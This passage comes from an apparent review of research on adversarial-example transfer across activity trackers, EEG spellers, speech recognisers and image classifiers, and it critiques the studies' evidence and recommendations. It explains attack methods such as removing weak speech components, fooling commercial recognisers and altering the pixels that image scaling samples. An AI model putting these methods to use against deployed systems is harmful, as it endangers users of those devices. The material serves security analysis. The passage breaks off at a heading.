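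Sah and Ghasemzadeh describe one random split of the participants in each dataset and report no such spreads. This matters most for Daily Log, where the seven participants were split into groups of three and four. Moving one person with an unusual walk between the groups could noticeably change what both models learned. Repeating the split many times would show whether the weak transfer in Daily Log comes from the dataset or from that particular split.

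### Brain signals from one person to another

Some of the clearest evidence on transfer between people comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) attacked two kinds of speller, systems that let people type by looking at characters on a screen. For each character an attacker might want typed, they computed a fixed perturbation and added it to the recording as the person spelled. These attacks are targeted, with 36 or 40 possible labels, so they are very unlikely to succeed by chance.

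One kind, the P300 speller, flashes the rows and columns of a grid of characters. The brain responds about a quarter to half a second after a flash of the row or column containing the character the user wants, and a classifier looks for that response. The other kind makes each character flicker at its own frequency. Looking at a character produces brain activity at the same frequency, which the speller matches to one of the 40 characters.

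Zhang and colleagues found that a perturbation computed on one person's recordings almost never worked on another person's for P300 spellers, but usually did for flicker-based ones. Some people were much more resistant than others. Random noise with the same energy had little or no effect on spelling in either system, so noise alone cannot explain the successful attacks.

The P300 classifier learned its filters and weights from each patient's recordings, while the flicker-based speller compares everyone's recordings with the same sine waves, at the screen's flicker frequencies. A perturbation containing a faint 13 Hz wave can therefore push anyone's recording towards the 13 Hz character. This suggests that an attack transfers between people when it exploits something the task imposes on everyone, rather than how one person's brain responds.

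Timing is another possible explanation. The P300 attack quickly lost its effect when it was slightly out of step with the flashes, while the flicker attack tolerated delays. If people's brains respond at slightly different times, a perturbation made for one person could be mistimed for another. Zhang and colleagues left the cause of the P300 failure to future research.

*SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, 2026) studies models that share their pretraining, meaning earlier training on a large general dataset. Several research groups have published EEG encoders, which are networks that turn a recording into a list of features. A developer can download one and adapt it to a task, such as detecting which movement a person is imagining. Here, the attacker has the public encoder and 20 labelled recordings per class, but cannot see or query the adapted model.

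The attacker runs the labelled recordings through the encoder and averages the features for each class. They then use a single gradient step to change a new recording so that its features are less like the average for the correct class and more like the averages for the other classes. The budget was a tenth of the signal's standard deviation, much smaller relative to the data than most budgets in the wearable experiments.

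For imagined movements, Cong and colleagues tested each model on a person whose recordings it had never seen. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. Across three encoders, each adapted in two ways, the attack lowered balanced accuracy by an average of 18.7 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for random noise. Across ten random choices of the attacker's labelled recordings, the standard deviation of each model's results was only 1.5 to 3.5 points.

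The attacker also received labelled recordings from a single outside person, made for another dataset with different equipment. The attack still lowered balanced accuracy by an average of 16.7 points (range 6.6 to 32.4). All of these attacks were untargeted, and every target model contained a version of the attacker's encoder. The results show that shared pretraining can outweigh differences in population and recording device, but leave open whether attacks would transfer between models trained separately from the start.

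### Personalising a model as a defence

Sah and Ghasemzadeh inferred from the failure of targeted attacks between groups that individual characteristics protect a model, and they advised developers to personalise models for each user. They wrote in their conclusions that personalisation would make a model secure against transferred attacks, but in their recommendations they wrote only that it has the potential to do so.

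The 2024 article does not test a personalised model. Each network in the split by users was trained on data from three to 15 people, and none was adapted to one wearer. The preprint by Sah and Ghasemzadeh describes the same split but does not recommend personalisation. It recommends nearest-neighbour classifiers and decision trees, which are no longer in the 2024 article's list of recommendations.

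The results also support the advice only against targeted attacks, since untargeted attacks transferred between groups. For some devices, the two kinds of attack are the same. Sah and Ghasemzadeh give the example of a fall detector that calls for help. If its only labels are "fall" and "no fall", any wrong answer is the one a targeted attack would aim for.

The experiments also altered recordings from the source group and gave them to a model trained on other people, whereas an attack on a real wearer would more likely alter that wearer's own signal. A personalised model handles that signal well before the attack, but the signal might be no harder to perturb. An attacker may also have data about the person. In *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors*, the attacker prepares perturbations for specific people and controls the ankle sensor in a system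 that also reads the chest and wrist.

The EEG studies give conflicting evidence on whether personalising a model protects it. The P300 results support personalisation, because classifiers trained on one patient's data resisted nearly all the perturbations made for other patients. But in the experiments by Cong and colleagues, models adapted to individual people lost more accuracy than models tested on people they had not been adapted to. Averaged over three tasks and three general-purpose encoders, balanced accuracy fell by about 28 points for the person-specific models (from 67 to 39 percent) and by about 18 points for the others (from 54 to 36 percent). The person-specific models started with higher accuracy, and the attacker's labelled recordings came from the same people, which probably helped the attack.

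An attack's success may depend heavily on how the developer personalises the model. Across both kinds of test, Cong and colleagues found an average loss of 32 points when the developer had trained only a new final layer on top of the public encoder, and 14 points when training had adjusted the whole network. A tracker that adapts only the last layer of a widely available model to its wearer would still share most of its network with a model an attacker can study.

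Developers also have reason to make models less sensitive to differences between people, because such models should work better for new users. *Embedded Inter-Subject Variability in Adversarial Learning for Inertial Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) describes a training method that makes a model represent each activity similarly whoever performs it. ("Adversarial" in the title refers to training with two opposing objectives.) If differences in gait stop targeted attacks from transferring, this method could also make those attacks transfer more easily.

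*Adversarial Examples in Embedded Systems*, Sah's master's thesis, reports that adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, improved an activity-recognition network's robustness to such examples by 49.1 percent in the worst case but reduced its accuracy on ordinary data by 13.2 percent. Researchers could get comparable figures for personalisation by adapting a general tracker to one wearer and attacking both the general and adapted versions with the same altered recordings of that person, with the alterations computed on a model trained on other people.

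## Activity trackers built from different datasets

An attacker will rarely have recordings from the same people or device as the tracker they want to fool. Sah and Ghasemzadeh tested this more realistic case by training the source model on one of their three datasets and the target model on another. The people, devices, placement and setting differ in every pair of datasets, and the filtering also differs in two of the three pairs.

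### What each pair had in common

| | UCI to MHEALTH | Daily Log to UCI | MHEALTH to Daily Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Different | Different | Different |
| Device | Phone, then body-worn sensor | Phone or watch, then phone | Body-worn sensor, then phone or watch |
| Placement | Waist, then chest, wrist or ankle | Wearer's choice, then waist | Chest, wrist or ankle, then wearer's choice |
| Setting | Laboratory, then outside it | Daily life, then laboratory | Outside the laboratory, then daily life |
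| Noise removal | Both | Target only | Source only |
| Number of labels | 6, then 11 | 6, then 6 | 11, then 6 |

Sah and Ghasemzadeh kept the other conditions as similar as they could. The datasets had the same sampling rate (50 Hz), window length (128 readings) and scale (−1 to 1), and both models in each pair were the same convolutional network with the same settings. Mismatched windows or sampling rates therefore cannot explain any failure to transfer. The experiments also give the attacker details that someone attacking a commercial tracker would mostly have to discover or guess.

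The method scales each dataset from −1 to 1 using that dataset's own smallest and largest readings, so the same acceleration can have different scaled values in different datasets. Suppose one dataset runs from −2 to 2 g and another from −4 to 4 g. When the wearer stands still, an axis in line with gravity reads 1 g, which becomes 0.5 in the first dataset and 0.25 in the second. For a target trained on the second dataset, an input of 0.5 from the first would correspond to twice normal gravity, even before the attacker changed anything.

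Gravity may also differ between the datasets because the UCI Machine Learning Repository separates it from body movement. With gravity removed, a person sitting still produces an almost flat line near zero on every axis. Sah and Ghasemzadeh don't state whether their networks received the total acceleration or only the movement. They also don't state which of MHEALTH's three sensors they used for these pairs, so the change in placement is uncertain.

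### Success at small and large budgets

The ranges below cover all five attacks:

| Source and target | Untargeted, ε = 0.1 | Untargeted, ε = 0.9 | Targeted, all budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI to MHEALTH | 0.03 to 0.19% | 0.03 to 40.23% | 0% |
| Daily Log to UCI | 5.47 to 25.28% | 6.01 to 82.52% | 0.05 to 11.70% |
| MHEALTH to Daily Log | 12.58 to 25.56% | 13.14 to 39.98% | 0% |

The first and third pairs had very similar targeted scores and peaks, but Sah and Ghasemzadeh's description of their results as very similar does not hold at small budgets. At ε = 0.1, the momentum attack fooled the Daily Log model more than 100 times as often as it fooled the MHEALTH model.

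In transfer from MHEALTH to Daily Log, increasing the perturbation budget ε ninefold raised the single-step attack's success rate only from 24 to 31 percent. Perhaps about a quarter of the counted windows were already so close to a boundary between two labels that almost any change would have moved them across it.

From UCI to MHEALTH, no attack reached a success rate of 1 percent at ε = 0.25. The MHEALTH model may be robust, or it may, perhaps like the chest model, have a default label for unfamiliar recordings. If that label were "standing", the success rate would cover only the windows in which people really were standing, and a small perturbation would leave the model's answer unchanged. The labels that the MHEALTH model gave to unaltered UCI recordings would show whether it has such a default, but Sah and Ghasemzadeh don't list them.

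The highest success rate against a target model was 82.52 percent, from Daily Log to UCI, using the single-step attack at ε = 0.9. Random guessing among six labels would be wrong about as often (83 percent). The iterative attack fooled the source model more often than the single-step attack did (99 percent against 91) but fooled the target less often (55 percent against 83). Since the single-step attack moves every reading by the full ε, the size of its perturbation may explain its greater success on the target better than anything the two models share.

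### Examples that fooled the target but not the source

Some of the targeted results from Daily Log to UCI are hard to call transfer. At ε = 0.1, the single-step attack produced the intended label 0.43 percent of the time on the source model and 11.51 percent of the time on the target. Most of the examples that worked on the target had therefore probably failed on the source model used to compute them.

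As ε rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the iterative attack's success rate rose from 52 to 97 percent on the source but fell from 11.7 to 4.2 percent on the target. If the examples exploited something the models shared, one would expect success on the target not to fall as success on the source rose.

Sah and Ghasemzadeh remark that targeted attacks transferred best at the smallest budget, but they don't explain why or name the target label for these pairs. In most of their other experiments it was "sitting". If it was "sitting" here too, the reason may be that someone who sits still produces a nearly constant signal. A small disturbance could shift a borderline window, such as one of a person standing, into "sitting", while a large one would add enough jitter to look like movement. If this explanation is right, random noise at each budget would produce much the same scores as the attack.

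### Accuracy on the other system's data

Sah and Ghasemzadeh explain the low transfer between datasets using a proposal by Ilyas and colleagues that models trained on similar data learn the same fragile patterns. They reasoned that a target model that correctly labels the source's unaltered recordings must have learned many of the same features, and should therefore be vulnerable to the same perturbations. To check this, they plotted the target's accuracy on the source's unaltered test data against the success of targeted examples from the iterative attack, for the different kinds of transfer. They report that success was directly proportional to accuracy.

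Other results from the same experiments do not fit this rule. The table combines accuracies and success rates that Sah and Ghasemzadeh report separately:

| Source and target | Target's accuracy on the source's data | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| UCI, neural network to support vector machine | 76% | 35% |
| Daily Log, neural network to support vector machine | 88% | 0.09% |
| MHEALTH, neural network to logistic regression | 90% | 72% |
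| MHEALTH, neural network to random forest | 96% | 5% |
| MHEALTH, chest to ankle | 19% | Almost 0% |
| MHEALTH, ankle to wrist | 20% | About 0% |
| MHEALTH, wrist to chest | 24% | Up to 80% |

The first four rows give the iterative attack at ε = 0.5, and the last three cover all attacks and budgets. The three pairs of body positions differ by 5 points in accuracy but by about 80 points in attack success. Between the two MHEALTH models trained on the same features, the more accurate one was much harder to fool. Sah and Ghasemzadeh also count transfer between users among the cases that support their rule. However, targeted attacks failed there even when the target labelled 81 percent of the source group's windows correctly.

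Accuracy can also miss knowledge that two models share. For example, a target that labels all the source's walking windows "climbing stairs" and all its standing windows "sitting" would have zero accuracy on those windows, even though it tells the two activities apart perfectly.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*, measured shared knowledge in a way that allows for such mismatches. They kept a trained model fixed, fitted a new final layer to data from the second task, and tested how well the resulting model performed. They proved that shared knowledge of this kind and adversarial transfer each indicate the other, provided that perturbations are small and the models are smooth. The proof covers every independent direction in which a perturbation could shift a model's output, whereas an ordinary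 attack uses only the most damaging one, so a single attack's success rate is only partial evidence of what two models share.

Liang and colleagues found a modest link between how well attacks transferred to a model and how well that model performed after refitting. They trained five architectures on one collection of photographs and refitted each to a second. They then attacked all five with adversarial examples computed on a model trained on the second collection, and divided the shift in each model's output by the shift that a white-box attack caused. The model with the highest accuracy after refitting, 78 percent, had a ratio of 0.61, but two models with accuracies of 28 and 55 percent had nearly the same ratio, about 0.34. The correlation between this ratio and the loss after refitting was −0.51, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation. In a similar test with language models,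 the ratio's correlation with confidence after refitting was 0.27, which accounts for about 7 percent.

As further support, Sah and Ghasemzadeh present two-dimensional maps that place similar windows close together. Adversarial examples overlap with the target's training windows on the map for transfer between algorithms but not on the map for transfer between datasets. However, for successful attacks they mapped the examples that the target had most confidently labelled as the activity the attacker wanted, while for failed attacks they mapped a random selection. This choice alone would make successful attacks look closer to the target's data.

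### Is distance between datasets the cause?

Sah and Ghasemzadeh concluded that similarity between the source and target datasets is the main reason for transfer, but they didn't measure that similarity independently of the models. UCI and MHEALTH had both undergone noise removal, yet this pair had the lowest transfer at small budgets. Transfer was most successful from Daily Log to UCI, where the noise removal differed but both datasets included phone recordings and had six labels. The people, placement and setting also varied across the three pairs, so these results can't isolate the effect of noise removal, device type or any other difference. As with the body positions, each pair also had a different target, which may account for some of the variation.

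Similar scores can occur even when source and target share a dataset, as they did in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*. Untargeted success on a second set of activity recordings in that paper rose from 0.1 percent at the smallest budget to 14.5 percent at the largest. Targeted attacks on models that identify people from Wi-Fi signals stayed at about 0 percent at every budget on one of the datasets. The budgets aren't comparable with those for motion data, but the pattern resembles the one from UCI to MHEALTH. Attributing the UCI to MHEALTH pattern to distance would require testing the same attacks, at the same four budgets, between two networks trained on the same raw windows. The comparison of six algorithms used summary features and only ε = 0.5, so it doesn't provide that test.

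Researchers who study ordinary accuracy have measured the distance between datasets more directly. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Napoli and Borin (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell which of two sets of recordings a window came from. They converted its accuracy into a score that is 0 when the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 when the classifier always separates them. Before the comparison, they gave all the recordings the same sampling rate, units and window length, and removed the effect of gravity.

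| What differs | Average separation | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Body position only | 0.912 | 6 |
| Dataset, with roughly the same position | 0.781 | 4 |
| Both | 0.876 | 18 |

Changing the position made the recordings differ more than changing the people, phone and procedure together. The averages come from different pairs, and all six position-only pairs come from a single dataset, which is probably why changing position alone scored higher than changing both position and dataset. With ordinary training, models were also less accurate on an unseen position, averaging about 48 percent, than on an unseen dataset, where they averaged about 68 percent. However, they had only three positions to learn from, compared with five datasets.

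Sah and Ghasemzadeh's results give little support to the view that a single overall distance, in this sense, determines transfer. If it did, attacks should transfer worse between body positions than between datasets. Instead, untargeted attacks succeeded up to 98 percent of the time between ankle and wrist, and at most 40 percent of the time in two of their three dataset pairs. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different recordings and the 98 percent figure may cover few windows.

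Sah and Ghasemzadeh include sensor type and processing in their list of four attributes, but none of their experiments varied either one alone. All three MHEALTH sensors were the same model, and the user and algorithm comparisons kept the processing fixed. The evidence for these two attributes therefore comes only from the dataset pairs, where everything else changed too.

*Towards Generalizable Human Activity Recognition* (2025), a survey of activity recognition research, distinguishes a change of device, which can alter sampling rate, sensitivity and noise, from a change of dataset, which can also alter the recording protocol, the surroundings and the way people label activities. Labelling could matter for Daily Log, whose collectors built their own labelling system. If two datasets define the boundary between standing and walking differently, a model trained on one will be less accurate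 on the other, even with identical sensors.

*HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark that tests models on unfamiliar data, removes some of these differences before it compares datasets. It selects sensors from the same body position, gives every window the same shape and keeps only the six activities that all four datasets contain. The same precautions would make an attack study easier to interpret. Researchers could isolate the effect of processing by filtering one set of recordings in two ways and training a model on each version. Strapping two different sensors together on the same wrist could isolate the effect of the device.

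Some differences between datasets that hardly affect ordinary accuracy may still affect an attack. *A benchmark for domain adaptation and generalization in smartphone-based human activity recognition* (Napoli, Duarte et al., 2024) lists measurement units, sampling rates and label encoding among the incompatibilities between public datasets. A developer can convert units before training and lose nothing, but an attacker who adds a fixed set of numbers to the target's input needs to know which conversion the developer chose.

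### Private data, noise and larger datasets

Sah and Ghasemzadeh advise developers to train on private data, because differences from the attacker's data protected the targets in their experiments. But private data can still resemble the attacker's. For example, a company that recorded 30 volunteers with phones at their waists would collect data much like the public UCI dataset. In the comparison between users, untargeted attacks transferred well in two of the three datasets even though the attacker had none of the target group's recordings.

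For developers who must use public data, the study suggests reducing its dimensions, removing non-robust samples or adding noise. It cites earlier work for the first two but tests none of the three, and it lists the absence of defences among its limitations. Reducing dimensions usually means principal component analysis, which replaces the 384 numbers in a window with a smaller set of combinations along which the training data vary most. If the developer keeps 96 combinations, a perturbation spread evenly over all 384 directions loses three-quarters of its squared length, and so half its length. But an attacker with similar recordings could run the same analysis and put the whole perturbation into the directions the developer is likely to keep.

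Noise might reduce transfer by making models learn different mappings, which is how Sah and Ghasemzadeh explain the weak transfer between algorithms on Daily Log. It could also make a tracker less accurate. The Daily Log models did poorly on people outside their training group, so whatever hindered attacks may also have made the models less accurate for new users.

Sah and Ghasemzadeh also recommend large datasets from daily life, because targets trained on Daily Log resisted attacks better than those trained on the two smaller datasets. Daily Log had the most windows but the fewest people, and it was the only dataset without noise removal. Their preprint said the reasons for its low transfer were unclear. The 2024 article attributes the low transfer to size, setting and lack of filtering together, without an experiment that separates them. Two simple checks would be to repeat the attacks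 after filtering the Daily Log recordings, and after cutting them down to MHEALTH's size.

The dataset pairs don't support the advice about size either. The model trained on MHEALTH, the smallest of the three datasets, was the hardest to fool at every budget up to 0.5. This counts against a general rule that larger datasets are safer, but it doesn't show that smaller ones are, because the sources differed between targets.

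### Nearest-neighbour models and decision trees

The preprint recommended nearest-neighbour classifiers and decision trees for two reasons. They were fooled less often than most other models by targeted examples computed on a neural network, and examples computed on them were supposed to transfer less well. Both models are non-parametric, meaning that their form depends on the training data instead of following a fixed formula with a set number of weights. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for instance, labels a window by a vote among the most similar training windows.

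The first finding holds only for targeted attacks on UCI. There, the targeted momentum attack succeeded least often on these two models, at 21 and 31 percent, compared with at least 55 percent on the other three. The untargeted version succeeded about equally often on all five. On Daily Log, targeted attacks succeeded least often on the support vector machine, at 0.6 percent, against 7 percent on the tree and 10 percent on the nearest-neighbour model.

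The second finding is true of the decision tree but not of the nearest-neighbour model. Sah and Ghasemzadeh computed untargeted examples on a nearest-neighbour model at ε = 0.5, replacing its vote with a smooth function that has a gradient. The examples fooled that model 86 percent of the time and the five others 77 to 90 percent of the time, about as often as examples computed on the neural network. These rates are close to the 83 percent that random answers would give, so they may be weak evidence about shared features. But they give a developer no reason to think an attacker with a nearest-neighbour model is at a disadvantage.

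A separate experiment also found a support vector machine hardest to fool. *A Genetic Attack Against Machine Learning Classifiers to Steal Biometric Actigraphy Profiles* describes attacks that make one person's activity records pass for another's. The researchers took 52 examples that had fooled one model and tried them on five classifiers trained on the same data, including a nearest-neighbour model. The support vector machine was fooled by 33 percent of the examples, and by only 2 percent when the researchers required a minimum confidence.

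Sah and Ghasemzadeh add that attacking non-parametric models directly takes far more computation, which may make it impractical on devices with limited resources. Bob computes the adversarial examples on his own system, so the tracker's limited resources don't constrain him. He can also use a neural network as the source, whatever kind of model Alice has chosen.

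## Speech and image systems that share the processing before the model

Speech and image recognition offer better evidence on shared processing than the activity trackers do, because systems with very different models often prepare their inputs in nearly the same way.

### From sound to text

*SoK: The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on automatic speech recognition (ASR), describes the usual processing steps before the model. A microphone turns speech into a series of readings, often 16,000 a second. The recogniser filters out noise and high frequencies, then cuts the signal into overlapping frames, usually 20 milliseconds long, which is 320 readings at that rate.

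The discrete Fourier transform converts each frame into a spectrum, which gives the strength of each frequency in the frame. Many recognisers then compress the spectrum in ways that imitate human hearing. They give more weight to the frequencies that matter for speech, take logarithms because people perceive loudness roughly logarithmically, and summarise the result in a short list of numbers. These numbers are the frame's features, most commonly mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs).

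The model uses the features to compute a probability for every character in every frame. A decoder then turns a string such as "llo-ckk" into the word "lock". Some newer recognisers learn their features from the raw readings instead of using fixed ones.

### Removing the quiet parts of speech

Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, looked for a weakness that speech recognisers would share regardless of their model. They suspected that recognisers depend on parts of the sound that people hardly need. In the result that gave the paper its title, a recogniser transcribed an altered recording of "no evil" as "Kenansville".

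The attack splits a recording into components, deletes those weaker than a threshold and rebuilds the sound from the rest. The attacker submits the result to a recogniser. If the transcription is still correct, the attacker raises the threshold, and if it is wrong, lowers it to preserve more of the sound. Each query halves the remaining range of thresholds, so 15 queries are enough, and the attacker needs no gradient. One version gets its components from the Fourier transform. Another uses singular spectrum analysis, which derives them from the recording itself.

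The researchers tested six speech recognisers and one speaker-identification system, Microsoft's Azure service. The recognisers were two from Google (one for clean speech and one for phone calls), Facebook's Wit, two generations of the DeepSpeech design, and CMU Sphinx, which relies mostly on older statistical methods.

They attacked single-word recordings of the 1,000 most common English words on five of the recognisers. Each recogniser eventually mistranscribed at least 85 percent of the words while the distortion stayed within a limit for comprehensible speech, based on the distortion that 2G phone compression adds. White noise did not have this effect, so poor sound quality alone does not explain the errors.

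In tests on whole sentences, the researchers deleted half the components of a single speech sound, which lasted 31 milliseconds on average. This often garbled the following words too. On a scale where 1 means the same words, the transcriptions of the altered and original audio scored 0.36 for Wit and 0.78 for Google's clean-speech model. The two DeepSpeech systems scored 0.4 and 0.7. The researchers suggested that this difference might come from the systems' features, since the first uses MFCCs and the second spectra, but the systems also differed in other ways.

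To check whether people could still follow the speech, the researchers had 61 participants transcribe a one-minute conversation over the phone. Average accuracy was 98 percent for the unaltered parts and 90 percent for the altered parts. The researchers called this difference insignificant because its p-value, 0.024, was above their preset threshold of 0.01, but it would have been significant at the 0.05 threshold that many studies use. The test therefore suggests that the attack makes speech slightly harder for people to understand, though it affects the recognisers far more.

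### One method for every recogniser, or one recording?

The same method worked on every system, but the researchers published only estimates of how often a single altered recording would fool several. They measured how hard a recogniser was to fool by the average distortion needed to fool it. They then counted how many recordings made for another recogniser had at least that much distortion, without testing them on that first recogniser.

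By this estimate, recordings made for Google's phone model would fool the other four recognisers 42 to 87 percent of the time, while those made for the first DeepSpeech system would fool the others only 3 to 31 percent of the time. The estimate assumes that success depends on the amount of distortion, regardless of which components the attack has removed. If that is right, an attacker should prepare recordings on the available recogniser that is hardest to fool, even if it has little in common with the target.

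The researchers attributed the attack's success across systems to the similar processing that comes before the models. However, the Fourier transform loses no information, so the processing does not by itself turn a small change in the sound into a large one. As the researchers themselves note, the recogniser fails because its model has learned to rely on the weak components. When they examined the second DeepSpeech system layer by layer, they found the largest relative changes in the early layers of the neural network. The results therefore fit Ilyas and colleagues' account of transfer at least as well, since models trained on speech may all learn to use the same fragile patterns. Training a version of one model on each of several kinds of features, and attacking each version, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

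### Attacks optimised on one recogniser

Attacks that follow a model's gradient transfer much less often in speech. For their survey, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues trained several DeepSpeech recognisers on the same recordings with the same settings. They chose 98 recordings that all the models transcribed correctly and altered them to make one model output a chosen phrase, such as "open the door". This produced 17,243 adversarial examples that worked on the source model. None made any of nine other models output the chosen phrase or rank it among its ten most likely transcriptions.

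Eight of the nine models started from different random weights. The ninth started from the same weights as the source and differed only because graphics processors do not always carry out calculations in the same order. A second attack method produced about 240,000 more examples, which also failed.

The examples failed even though the source and target shared their processing, architecture, training data and, in one case, starting weights. But the result concerns only targeted attacks. An example that failed to produce "open the door" may still have made the target mistranscribe the recording, which would have counted as a success in the Kenansville study.

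The survey also shows that transfer depends on the target phrase. When the target was the source model's second-ranked transcription of the recording, 6.5 percent of low-distortion examples and 40 percent of high-distortion examples transferred. When it was the third-ranked transcription, 3 percent of low-distortion examples and 31 percent of high-distortion examples transferred.

### Examples that reached commercial services

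In *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) disputed the survey's conclusion that such attacks almost never transfer. They used the same gradient method on an early version of DeepSpeech, but made the examples withstand random noise. For five of ten phrases, some examples also worked on Microsoft's speech service.

| Phrase | Worked on the source | Also worked on the next DeepSpeech version | Also worked on Microsoft's service |
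|---|---|---|---|
| "where is my car" | 141 | 140 | 120 |
| "how is the weather" | 78 | 13 | 75 |
| "open the front door" | 59 | 10 | 13 |
| "open the website" | 69 | 0 | 30 |
| "turn off the light" | 92 | 0 | 87 |

In the last two rows, adversarial examples transferred to a commercial product but not to the next version of the recogniser used to make them, so similarity between systems predicts these results poorly.

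Chen and colleagues counted successes generously. An example succeeded on Microsoft's service if the phrase appeared anywhere in the service's five most likely transcriptions. The examples for each phrase were also saved every ten steps from a single run of the attack on one two-second song clip, so 87 successes out of 92 amount to little more than one independent success.

The perturbations were also loud, since the song had only about 2 to 16 times their power. Chen and colleagues argued that earlier examples failed because they contained only weak features of the intended phrase. A perturbation that is loud and resistant to noise may partly contain the sound of the phrase, which any competent recogniser could respond to, whatever processing or model it used.

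Other attacks have succeeded against commercial products by using more knowledge of the target. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025) describes Devil's Whisper, an attack that trains a surrogate on a product's answers. It fooled assistants from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Chen and colleagues used the Devil's Whisper code to make adversarial examples for two phrases that worked on both Google's and Microsoft's transcription services.

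CommanderSong, an earlier attack that hides commands in music, transferred from the open-source recogniser Kaldi to a product from the Chinese company iFlytek, but not to DeepSpeech. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues suspected that iFlytek had adapted Kaldi's trained model. Chen and colleagues instead attributed the transfer to the random noise used in making the examples. Outsiders could not easily determine which explanation was right, which is a general difficulty with tests on commercial products.

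### Recognisers with the same kind of pretraining

Since about 2020, developers have built many speech recognisers by first training a model to predict hidden parts of unlabelled recordings (self-supervised pretraining), then training it further on a smaller set of recordings with transcripts (fine-tuning). Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) found in *Watch What You Pretrain For* that targeted attacks transfer between such models even when the perturbation is quiet.

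Researchers altered 85 recordings so that speech recognisers would transcribe them as unrelated sentences. They used two pretrained recognisers, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, as joint sources and a third model to decide when to stop. The speech had about 1,000 times the power of the perturbation. Six other models pretrained on similar audiobook recordings produced 50 to 81 percent of the target words. Two models pretrained on other or more varied recordings produced about 20 percent, and four without self-supervised pretraining produced 6 to 8 percent.

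To isolate the effect of pretraining, Olivier and colleagues compared wav2vec 2.0 models that had all learned from the same 960 hours of transcribed speech:

| Self-supervised pretraining | Characters of the wanted sentence produced by the target |
|---|---|
| Source and target, separately | 25 to 47% |
| Only one of them | 2 to 11% |
| Neither | 19 to 23% |

Two unrelated sentences match on 15 to 20 percent of their characters, so only the first row is clearly above chance. The models without pretraining were less accurate, which could have affected the comparison, but attacks also transferred to pretrained models that were equally inaccurate because they had learned from only one or ten hours of transcripts. Attacks built on those pretrained models transferred poorly.

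Olivier and colleagues explained the results by arguing that an attack must control many features to force a whole sentence, so it transfers only if the source and target have learned many of the same ones. A recogniser trained only to transcribe can succeed with a small subset of the features in speech, and two such recognisers may learn different subsets. A model trained to predict hidden audio must learn nearly all of them. The researchers did not measure this overlap, but two further experiments support the idea that attacks with harder goals transfer less. An attack that only had to add "But" to the start of a transcription transferred 18 percent of the time between small recognisers. With image classifiers, transfer fell from above 30 percent to near chance as the attack had to fix the order of more labels.

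This effect may reach some speech models but not others. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to disturb three seconds of live speech. They measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Perturbations made for wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's error rate from 2 percent to an average of 11 percent, and those made for HuBERT gave wav2vec 2.0 an average error rate of 8 percent. The error rate of Whisper-small, a recogniser from OpenAI, stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4 percent.

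Whisper converts sound to a spectrogram first, while the self-supervised models wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT take the raw waveform. This difference may not be what limits transfer between them, because Whisper also has a different decoder and was trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed speech. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports that adversarial examples made with Whisper-small as the surrogate did transfer to self-supervised recognisers. That attack alters features from a self-supervised model and rebuilds the speech from them, which may be why it works on recognisers of that kind.

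There is also evidence that a shared processing step can hinder an attack. Olivier and colleagues cite a 2022 study that lists MFCC features among the factors that make optimised attacks on speech transfer less well.

### How a few pixels decide a small image

In image recognition, the resizing step can matter more than the model. A classifier usually accepts images of one fixed size, so the system must first shrink larger ones. Chen and colleagues cite attacks on this step by Xiao and colleagues (2019) and Quiring and colleagues (2020), in which an image shows one thing at full size and something else after scaling.

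Suppose a system reduces a photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 32 by 32, the input size of LeNet-5, an early digit recogniser. Each pixel of the small image represents a block of 1,024 pixels in the original. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one pixel from each block and discards the other 1,023. An attacker can therefore replace the entire small image by changing 1,024 of the photograph's 1,048,576 pixels, or about 0.1 percent. To a person, these changes may look like faint specks.

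Other methods use more of the block:

| Scaling method | Pixels that count in each block | Largest effect of changing one pixel by 100 brightness levels |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 100 levels |
| Bilinear, fixed window, sampling midway between four pixels | 4 | 25 levels |
| Area averaging | 1,024 | 0.1 level |

With area averaging, the attacker has to raise the whole block by an average of 100 levels to raise a pixel in the reduced image by 100, and anyone looking at the photograph would see the change. The smallest perturbation that works has 32 times the Euclidean length of the one needed with nearest-neighbour scaling. Bilinear scaling, which blends the pixels nearest to each sampling point, is also much safer if the software widens its window as the reduction grows, so that every pixel contributes.

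The attacker has to know the scaling method and the size of the small image, because these determine which pixels affect the small image. If the system shrinks the photograph to 28 by 28 instead, it samples a pixel about every 37 positions rather than every 32, so it misses most of the altered ones. The attacker does not need to know the model's weights, architecture or training data. The small image shows what the attacker chose, so a more accurate model is more likely to give the label the attacker wants. For the same reason, a targeted attack is no harder than an untargeted one, unlike in the speech and tracker experiments.

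Chen and colleagues suggested that a similar attack might work on speech, because some recognisers reduce the number of readings per second before analysing them, but they knew of no example. If a system reduced 16,000 readings a second to 8,000 by dropping every other one, a tone at 7,000 Hz would turn into one at 1,000 Hz, where it could interfere with speech. Filtering out everything above 4,000 Hz beforehand prevents this, much as averaging protects an image. Without such an attack, reducing the number of readings has mostly helped defenders, because it removes part of an ordinary adversarial perturbation.

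### Where to make the repair

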